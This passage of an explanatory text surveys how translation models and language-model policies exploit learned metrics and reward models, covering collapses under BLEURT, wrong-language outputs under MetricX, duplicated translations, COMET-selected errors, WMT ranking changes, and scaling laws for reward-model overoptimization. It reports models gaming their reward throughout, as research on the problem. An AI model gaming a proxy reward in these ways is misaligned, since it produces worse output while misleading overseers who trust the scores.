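
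### Two explanations

Yan and colleagues blame the collapses partly on skewed training data. The English–German training text contains many hotel reviews with sentences like "The room was clean and comfortable." A model trained on so many of these sentences produces them easily, so they can appear among the candidates even when the source is about something else. The researchers suspect that BLEURT scores them too highly because its own training data have a similar skew.

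This explains well why the universal translation is a hotel review, but less well why it scores 0.90 against the letter "a". Removing the reviews and retraining would have tested the idea directly, but the researchers didn't do this. The German-to-English model learned from the same sentence pairs and didn't collapse under BLEURT, so the skew alone can't explain the collapse.

Their other explanation concerns how a metric computes its score, and it fits BARTScore well. Language models give repeated text high probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that BART gives each of the 20 tokens in a good translation a probability of 0.3. The average log probability is then −1.2. In a repetitive string of 40 tokens, the first three might have a probability of only 0.001, and the other 37, which continue the repetition, 0.95. The average is (3 × −6.91 + 37 × −0.05)/40, or about −0.57, so the nonsense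 scores better. Using only the recall half of BARTScore didn't solve the problem, because the translation model then learned endings that it could attach to a correct translation without lowering the score.

Learned metrics can also score unfamiliar text too low. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, searched for small edits to German-to-English translations that sharply lowered a metric's score, then had people rate the results. On translations from 2022, some kinds of edit reduced the correlation with human ratings by more than 0.2 for BLEURT and more than 0.4 for COMET, mostly because the metrics penalized the edits too heavily. Training on such scores can steer a model away from good wording. The edited translations were in English, so BLEURT's good behaviour when used to tune models that translate into English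 doesn't mean that its English scores are reliable everywhere.

### Adding a second signal

Yan and colleagues tested two remedies on the English-to-German model. One mixes minimum risk training with the ordinary likelihood objective, much as Google's translator and the better of the ROUGE-trained summarizers did:

L = λ × L(risk) + (1 − λ) × L(likelihood)

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while the metrics trained on human ratings improved.

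The other remedy is to reward the model with an ensemble of two metrics. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to BLEURT stopped the collapse. The researchers measured the variety of the output by its entropy, which is 11.55 bits if all 3,003 sentences are different. Tuning on BLEURT alone had reduced it to 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences, and both ensembles restored it to 11.55.

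With BLEURT and COMET as the reward, COMET and UniTE scores rose by about 14.5%. The rise in COMET is unsurprising, since it was part of the reward. The ensemble of BLEURT and BERTScore gives better evidence, because COMET and UniTE were held-out evaluators, meaning they were not part of that reward, and both still improved significantly.

An ensemble helps only if the second metric gives a low score to whatever exploits the first. BARTScore would have met this condition for the German hotel reviews, where it fell by 20%. But when tuning on BLEURT ruined the English-to-Chinese model, BARTScore rose by 2%.

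### The same problem with a newer metric

Researchers have kept using learned metrics as rewards. *RIVAL* (2025) describes a method that rewards individual tokens according to the severity of the errors that xCOMET, a successor to COMET, detects in them. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model with MetricX, a leading metric in the 2024 translation-metrics competition, as the reward. They wanted to improve translation for languages with few reference translations, so they used MetricX in a mode that needs only the source and the output.

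In that mode, MetricX cannot determine which language the output should be in. After reinforcement learning on MetricX alone, 92% of outputs were in the wrong language, up from 8%, despite a small KL penalty. A much smaller model learned to write its translation twice. Liu and colleagues think MetricX, which can also take a reference translation as input, treated the second copy as the reference.

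Liu and colleagues first added a language check, which gave any output in the wrong language the lowest possible MetricX score. This cut wrong-language outputs to 4%, but on translations into the main test languages, a variant of BLEU was 13.7, down from 18.8 before any tuning. They attribute the fall to added content that wasn't in the source. xCOMET did not detect the problem and rose from 69.5 to 73.0. They then added a reward for matching each word of the source to a word of the translation, which penalizes both additions and omissions. The BLEU variant rose to 20.9, and xCOMET stayed above its starting point, at 72.4.

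People also preferred the final model's translations to the original model's. From English to Kannada, they chose the final model's translation 51% of the time and the original's 10%, and judged the rest equal. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 24%.

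## Picking translations by COMET and checking them with people

A developer can also use a learned metric without training on it, by generating many translations of a sentence and using the metric to choose one. This does not change the model's weights, and it limits how far the output can drift because the choice is only among translations the model already produces. People have often preferred translations chosen this way to the model's ordinary output. But some choices raised the COMET score while making the translations worse, and checking with a second metric would not always have revealed the problem.

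### Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Neural translators usually use beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel, drops the less probable ones and returns the most probable translation it finds.

Reranking replaces that last step with a metric. The metric has to be reference-free, meaning it needs only the source and the candidate, because new text comes without a human translation. The candidate with the highest score becomes the output, so this is best-of-n with the metric as the proxy. A developer with several such metrics can rerank by a weighted sum of their scores.

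Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gets round the missing reference by using the candidates themselves as stand-ins for it. It picks the candidate y with the highest average score against all N candidates:

ŷ = arg max (1/N) × Σ u(yⱼ, y)

Here u(yⱼ, y) is the score that a reference-based metric, such as COMET or BLEURT, gives to y when yⱼ serves as the reference. In effect, MBR decoding chooses the candidate that the metric rates as most similar to the others. It needs N² metric calculations, while reranking needs N.

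Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces four candidate translations, A, B, C and D, of a German sentence about a train. Under the metric, the similarity is 0.9 between A and B, 0.8 between A and C, and 0.7 between B and C. D has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others.

| Candidate | Reference-free score | Average similarity to the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A: The train arrives at eight. | 0.80 | 0.60 |
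| B: The train comes at eight. | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| C: The train gets in at 8. | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| D: The room was lovely. | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The reference-free metric overrates D, so reranking outputs D, a sentence about a room. MBR decoding outputs A, but it would do much worse if most of the candidates were bad, because it would then pick a typical bad one.

### Sixteen rises in COMET

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared four selection methods with beam search:

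- a reranker using only COMET-QE, the reference-free version of COMET
- a tuned reranker, which added up four reference-free metrics and the model's own log probability, with weights set to maximize COMET on a validation set
- MBR decoding with COMET
- a combination in which the tuned reranker drew up a shortlist and MBR decoding chose from it.

They chose COMET and COMET-QE partly because these had the highest reported correlations with human judgments. Two models were large and had won a 2019 competition, and two were small and trained on about 200,000 sentence pairs each. All translated from English. For each of the four datasets, professional translators rated 300 sentences from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (the same meaning, naturally expressed). The table gives the average human rating, with the COMET score in brackets.

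| Method | German, large model | Russian, large model | German, small model | French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 (0.580) | 3.62 (0.536) | 3.68 (0.303) | 3.92 (0.481) |
| COMET-QE reranker | 4.19 (0.601) | 3.25 (0.621) | 3.67 (0.407) | 3.63 (0.555) |
| Tuned reranker | 4.33 (0.628) | 3.65 (0.644) | 3.90 (0.472) | 4.05 (0.639) |
| MBR decoding | 4.27 (0.636) | 3.66 (0.624) | 3.79 (0.448) | 4.05 (0.613) |
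| Combination | 4.30 (0.642) | 3.72 (0.674) | 3.83 (0.501) | 4.09 (0.661) |

COMET rose in all 16 comparisons with beam search. Human ratings fell in five, including all four that used the COMET-QE reranker. Two of those drops were only 0.01, too small to be evidence of harm, but the drops for Russian (0.37) and French (0.29) were large. Ratings rose in the other 11 comparisons, seven of them by a statistically significant amount.

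The size of a method's COMET gain was a poor predictor of its human rating. For Russian, the COMET-QE reranker and MBR decoding reached almost the same COMET score, but people rated the reranker's translations 3.25 and MBR's 3.66.

Fernandes and colleagues then had experts mark every error in the large models' translations as minor, major or critical. For Russian, the tuned reranker cut major and critical errors from 288 to 186 and improved the overall expert score from 79.8 to 86.0. For German, it cut these errors from 139 to 109, but the improvement in the score, from 95.7 to 96.2, wasn't statistically significant. The COMET-QE reranker increased major and critical errors to 334 for Russian and 204 for German. MBR decoding alone reduced them for Russian but increased them for German.

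The tuned reranker worked even though its weights were chosen to maximize COMET, probably because it had only five weights to adjust. A translation that COMET-QE overrates could still score poorly on the other three metrics or on the model's own probability. The old statistical translators had similar protection because they had only a few weights to tune on BLEU.

### Better translations with a lower BLEU

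MBR decoding has succeeded more clearly with BLEURT. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and applied MBR decoding with several metrics. Professional translators marked the errors in the resulting translations. The table shows error scores for English to German, where 1 is equivalent to one minor error per sentence and 5 to one major error.

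| Method | BLEU | BLEURT | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

Selection by BLEURT reduced errors significantly even though BLEU fell by almost nine points. An older version of BLEURT did slightly better, with an error score of 1.57 and a BLEU of 29.2. A developer who checked only BLEU would have rejected the best translations in the experiment. BLEU fell because the chosen translations used less common wording. The model assigned them much lower probabilities than its beam search output. From German to English, BLEURT-based selection also had a lower error score than beam search, but the difference wasn't significant.

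The same method failed with a weaker model. When Freitag and colleagues drew the candidates from a model with 93 million parameters instead of 375 million, selecting by BLEURT still raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but translators' ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. With the larger model, the ratings had risen from 4.47 to 4.67. With a weak model, MBR decoding has both worse candidates to choose from and worse stand-ins for the reference. Mixing the two models' candidates suggested that the worse candidates matter more than the worse stand-ins.

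Freitag and colleagues also reranked the larger model's 1,000 samples with two versions of COMET-QE, each among the best reference-free metrics in its year's competition. Ratings fell from beam search's 4.47 to 4.05 with the 2020 version and 3.44 with the 2021 version. Some of the chosen translations, like candidate D above, were unrelated to the source. The researchers suggest that MBR decoding avoids such translations because it penalizes candidates that differ from the rest, whereas reranking relies entirely on the metric.

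Reranking by a single reference-free metric has since worked much better. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used CometKiwi, a newer reference-free metric from the COMET family, to pick the best of 1,024 translations by Qwen2.5 language models. Four bilingual annotators scored 50 English-to-Japanese passages for each setting.

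| Model size (parameters) | One translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Fifty passages is a small sample, but all five models improved, the small ones by a lot. The baseline was one randomly sampled translation, which is easier to beat than beam search. Better candidates probably helped too. Tan and colleagues' sampling method excluded the least probable words, whereas Freitag and colleagues had sampled from the model's full distribution, which produces more nonsense that a metric can score too highly.

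### Wrong numbers and misspelled names

MBR decoding can also serve as a test of the metric, since it searches a large set of unusual translations for the ones the metric scores highest. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used it to look for flaws in COMET, sampling 100 translations per sentence between English and German. For a German sentence about a musician leaving a band in 1970, MBR decoding with COMET selected a translation that gives the year as 1980. In another case, it selected one that misspells the name of Algeria's president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". It selected translations with errors like these even though most of the other candidates had the correct number or name.

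Amrhein and Sennrich checked by hand how often the numbers in the chosen translations were wrong. The error rate was about 4.4% with BLEU as the selection metric, 4.6% with chrF++ (a variant of chrF), 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET, and 16.6% with a 2021 version.

They then measured how much COMET penalizes such errors. They changed one detail in a correct translation and recorded how far its average score against the 100 samples fell. The score fell by an average of 0.037 when they changed a number, 0.068 when they changed a name and 0.232 when they changed an ordinary noun. Repeating the test with human references gave larger drops in the same order, so the imperfect samples that MBR decoding uses in place of references aren't the whole explanation.

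An earlier test, in the 2021 metrics competition, did not reveal the problem. COMET mostly scored a correct translation higher than one with swapped numbers, but a penalty of any size is enough to pass that test. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a translation with the wrong year can easily make up 0.037 points by having a better noun.

This flaw matters much more for selection than for evaluation. Beam search got numbers right more often than any version of MBR decoding that Amrhein and Sennrich tried, so a metric that barely penalizes wrong numbers can still rank ordinary systems well. When the metric is used to choose the output, those errors become more common.

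Correlation was also almost useless for telling whether the flaw had been reduced. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on its original 640,000 or so examples plus 61,000 with altered numbers or names, which were given lower scores. Translations chosen with the retrained metric contained fewer wrong numbers and names, though it still did worse on numbers than BLEU. Its average correlation with human rankings of systems stayed within 0.006 of the original's.

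### Checking with a related metric

Pombal and colleagues use the term "metric interference" for using the same metric, or a related one, both to build a system and to evaluate it. Evaluating with a different metric can also mislead, as the results above show. In the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, BLEURT rose on all four datasets under the COMET-QE reranker, although human ratings fell. BLEU fell on all four, but it also fell when the tuned reranker chose among the large models' translations, even though people rated its choices slightly higher than beam search's translations.

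Tan and colleagues found a more extreme case in English to Icelandic, which the Qwen models handle badly. For a sentence about prison oversight, the top-scoring of 1,024 candidates was almost entirely in Chinese. It scored 0.80 on CometKiwi, while a single sample in garbled Icelandic scored 0.30. As the number of candidates grew, scores also rose steadily on all the neural metrics the researchers used as checks. Only scores on the metrics based on matching words or characters fell, and they fell for every model except the largest.

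Pombal and colleagues studied the problem one translation at a time. They used Tower-v2, a language model built for translation, and applied MBR decoding with COMET to 20 candidates per sentence. From English to Chinese, this raised COMET from 87.2 to 88.4 and lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. For comparison with an improvement that didn't involve any metric, they replaced the 7-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2 with the 70-billion-parameter one.

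COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had got better or worse in more than 70% of cases with the larger model, but in about 63% with MBR decoding. For roughly a third of the MBR translations, COMET rose while chrF dropped. Where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost two points. When two ordinary systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

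Some of that third may be real improvements that chrF can't detect, just as selecting translations by BLEURT reduced errors even though it lowered BLEU. But Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human scores for English-to-Chinese translations from 2024.

The distortion also affects related metrics. Selecting translations with BLEURT raised COMET more than the change in chrF would predict, though less so than selecting with COMET itself. Scores from the two metrics correlate at 0.75 across individual translations, and the researchers attribute such correlations to similar training data and architectures. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. LLM judges have the same weakness. Selecting Chinese-to-English translations with either Prometheus 2 or InstructScore improved that judge's own score but lowered both COMET and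 chrF.

Using a metric to filter training data had milder effects. Pombal and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three reference-free metrics. The model trained on data selected by a given metric scored highest on that metric. But filtering also beat random selection on nearly all the metrics, including BLEU. For English to Chinese, BLEU rose from 21.7 to between 23.1 and 26.2.

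This makes sense because filtering affects the output only indirectly, through what the model learns, while MBR decoding applies the metric to every sentence. But without human ratings, the experiment can't show which filter was best, since each metric gave its own filter the highest score.

### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MintAdjust, that needs no human ratings. It works in two steps.

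1. Take translations by a model that didn't use the interfering metric, here COMET, to select its output. Train a regression model to predict each translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, such as chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
2. Apply the regression to the system that did use COMET, and replace its actual COMET scores with the predicted ones.

If translations with a certain set of scores on the other metrics normally get 0.85 from COMET, and one chosen by COMET gets 0.89, MintAdjust lowers its score to about 0.85. The correction is incomplete because choosing by COMET also inflates some of the other metrics' scores, which MintAdjust uses to predict the COMET score. The researchers hope that using several metrics dilutes this bias.

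The researchers tested the method on 11 language pairs from the 2024 competition at WMT, the main machine translation conference. Automatic metrics ranked one entry, a version of Tower-v2 that used MBR decoding with COMET, first in all 11 pairs, but human raters did not. For each comparison between this system and another, the researchers calculated two p-values for whether one system was better, one from the human ratings and one from the metric. Accuracy is 1 minus the absolute difference between the two p-values, averaged over all comparisons.

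| Metric | Accuracy against all systems | Accuracy against the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The improvement over uncorrected COMET is negligible against all systems and small against the strongest ones. A variant that used only reference-based metrics and learned from the other systems in the competition reached 0.8656 against all systems. That is more encouraging, but the researchers tried many variants on the same test data, so the best variant's score is probably too high.

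The most useful result in the table may be that xCOMET and MetricX were slightly less accurate than COMET. Switching to another neural metric, as careful developers normally do, would not have helped here.

### How WMT responded

By 2025, WMT's organizers expected some entrants to have optimized the metrics that would score them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour systems that used reranking or MBR decoding. To reduce this bias, they averaged metrics of different kinds. For most language pairs these were xCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, both given the GEMBA-ESA grading instructions. But some entrants had already used GEMBA-ESA as a training reward.

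The different kinds of metric sometimes ranked entries very differently. In English to Czech, an entry called Laniqo scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on xCOMET, 0.608 to 0.574, but much lower with the GPT-4.1 judge, 69.9 to 91.5. Tuning to a metric could produce this pattern, though the scores alone can't establish that it did. The average placed Laniqo just ahead of Anthropic's Claude 4, which scored 83.0 with the GPT-4.1 judge.

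*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) describes how professional annotators produced the official 2025 ranking. The organizers couldn't afford to have people evaluate every entry, so they used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 systems per language pair. For the rest, the automatic ranking was the final result. An entrant could still gain from tuning to the metrics, by taking a place in the human evaluation that would otherwise have gone to another system.

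To close this gap, the organizers promised in *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) in March 2026 that people would evaluate all systems, with no use of automatic metrics to reduce their number. To keep the cost down, WMT (2026) planned to adjust the sampling as results came in, so that annotators would see progressively fewer translations from the weaker systems. It also reserved the right to remove obviously bad outliers.

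## Reward models measured against a stronger reward model

Human ratings are expensive, so the translation experiments collected them at only a few points, usually before and after optimization. Those ratings can show whether optimizing a proxy helped, but not when it stopped helping. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tracked the whole course of optimization by replacing the human judges with a large reward model, which can cheaply score every answer at every step.

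### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model usually learns from comparisons. A labeler reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer collects thousands of these choices. The reward model itself is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r. Under the standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores determines how likely a labeler is to prefer one to the other:

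P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that a labeler will prefer A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler did prefer A and 1.31 if the labeler preferred B. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Since the loss depends only on differences between scores, their zero point is arbitrary.

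Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this method at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The resulting reward model had 6 billion parameters.

Collecting comparisons is slow. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' time to collect training data for their summarization models. They also drew a rough overoptimization curve from human judgments. The reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences at the far end of that curve. But every point on such a curve requires new comparisons, and fitting a formula requires many precise points.

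### A reward model in place of the labelers

Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the labelers with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model, which they called the gold model. Its score served as the trusted metric. The experiment had four steps.

1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers in each pair, and the one with the higher score counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for validation.
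3. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learned from the other 90,000. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. The researchers optimized a policy against the proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way.

The researchers trained the proxy only on the gold model's choices, not its scores, just as an ordinary reward model is trained on people's choices. They rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1 and shifted them so that the starting policy's average was 0.

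Measuring best-of-n took especially little compute because the same pool of answers can be used for every n. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on the mathematics, explains the method. Suppose the proxy ranks four answers from worst to best, and n is 2. Of the six possible pairs, the proxy picks the worst answer in none and the other three in one, two and three pairs respectively. Weighting the four answers' gold scores by 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 and adding them gives the expected gold score of best-of-2 without new samples.

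The KL divergence needs no measurement at all, because Gao and colleagues took it to be

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* later proved that this is only an upper bound. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the n samples rarely include a repeat. If a policy has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

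### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R followed a simple formula for each method:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate when d is very close to 0.

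The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. The score returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL divergence.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β ln d − β, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β × e^(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

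With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to an n of about 147.

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer who overshoots to n = 1,000 loses little. Best-of-16 achieves 90% of the possible gain. Best-of-60,000 is about as good as best-of-4 but requires 15,000 times as many samples.

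A formula with two free coefficients can fit many curves after the fact, so Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it when they had results only up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The formula predicted the new gold scores well. Their reinforcement-learning formula also extrapolated well from small divergences to larger ones, but this was a weaker test because they had already seen the data when they chose the formula. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which kept rising.

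Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 before true quality started to fall. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer, because a policy can move a long way from its starting point in directions that don't affect the reward, which increases KL divergence without optimizing anything. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize.

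### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Even a small fall in β can move the peak a long way, because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. If α is 0.6, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 16 to one of 55 and raises the peak gold score from 1.0 to 1.5.

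More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655. Weak evidence also suggested that two proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and data. If this held generally, accuracy benchmarks for reward models would be a good guide to which ones are safe to optimize.

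The larger policy did not exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so the finding may not extend to much larger policies.

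The KL penalty result is more surprising, since developers add the penalty to prevent overoptimization. For a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but no higher gold scores. The penalty only stopped the policy from moving too far, which the developer could also have done by ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

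They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

The last term is the benefit of the fresh labels. It can't grow without limit, because the formula fails when the stages become very short. The researchers didn't test the prediction.

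### How far the data let a developer optimize

The 2022 experiments did not settle how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, because the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived an answer in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* and tested it with newer models. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the possible gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

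Their upper bound on the gain is

s × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where s is the standard deviation of quality among the possible answers and p is the share of answers that are relevant to any given prompt.

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can't do better than choose the best of these. If quality is normally distributed, the best of m answers is on average at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. The KL divergence imposes a separate limit of √(2K) standard deviations, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

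Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1 when n is large, so n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the returns from extra data diminish quickly. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about a quarter.

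The gold model was a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A Qwen3 policy wrote the answers to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. The researchers then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy achieved.

For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) formula also fitted well for the larger proxies, and when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. These results rule out rapid growth, but they are weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies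 with noise-free labels, statistical tests did favour the square root.

The advice about K is hard to apply because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. A developer can use the rule to decide how much to raise the limit as data accumulate, but not where to start. The fits also concern only the height of the peak, not whether it occurs at the recommended K. Aouad and colleagues tested an idealized version of reinforcement learning by reweighting answers that the policy had already produced, without training the policy.

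### The same rise and fall without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the labelers' choices. Its loss is the same as the one above, except that an answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before training. DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, so one might hope that it would avoid overoptimization.

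Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat the reference summaries. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, the summaries were best after training on only 25% of the data, and continuing for one full pass, as is common, made them worse.

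The reinforcement-learning formula from 2022 fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so neither of the two original formulas is clearly better for these data. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues found that policy size mattered. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. This may be because the policy in these methods is also the reward model, so a small policy is also a small proxy.

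### The gold model is a proxy too

All the gold scores above come from a model that imitates people imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models like the 2022 gold model correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers who hadn't contributed to the models' training data. This is a good result, since labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, but it leaves many errors for a policy to exploit.

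Gao and colleagues' sample questions include the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 chose "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 chose an answer about how potholes let in water and damage vehicles, which has the highest gold score of the three, 0.55.

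The design can detect only the errors that the proxy adds to those of the gold model. If both models overrate long answers, padding an answer raises both scores and no gap appears. This probably happened to some extent in the 2022 experiments, because the gold model and all the proxies had the GPT-3 architecture. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup misses any mismatch between the gold model's labels and what people want. Quality as judged by people therefore probably peaks earlier than the gold curves suggest.

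A gold model's consistency can also make overoptimization look milder than it is. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models on preferences from three sources and evaluated them with judges of the same kind.

- With crowdworkers, win rates rose and then fell as optimization continued, which confirms the basic shape of the curve with real people.
- With a pool of 13 simulated annotators, whose labels the researchers flipped 25% of the time during training, the same thing happened.
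- With a single GPT-4 prompt, there was no overoptimization at all, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than reinforcement learning, which was not what the human data showed.

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, so by the usual standard it was an excellent substitute. But it was far more consistent, with a new label differing from the majority of earlier ones about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. Dubois and colleagues suggest that noisy human labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to overoptimize. Training on GPT-4's labels instead raised the win rate among human judges from 44% to 50%. But it would be a mistake to use GPT-4's judgments to decide how long to train on human labels. The labels in the 2022 experiments were perfectly consistent, which is another reason to suspect that their curves are optimistic.

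Going back to human judges only partly solves this problem. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warns against evaluating a model with the same labelers who trained it, because a good result shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those labelers. Human judges are also expensive. Dubois and colleagues estimated that 1,000 comparisons cost $300 with crowdworkers and $12 with their simulated pool.

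At these prices, it isn't surprising that researchers still use gold models, especially to compare reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) tests three reward models using best-of-n up to n = 405. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its selections the highest scores, but they had the lowest gold scores. A comparison like this is fairly safe if the gold model's errors don't favour any of the reward models.

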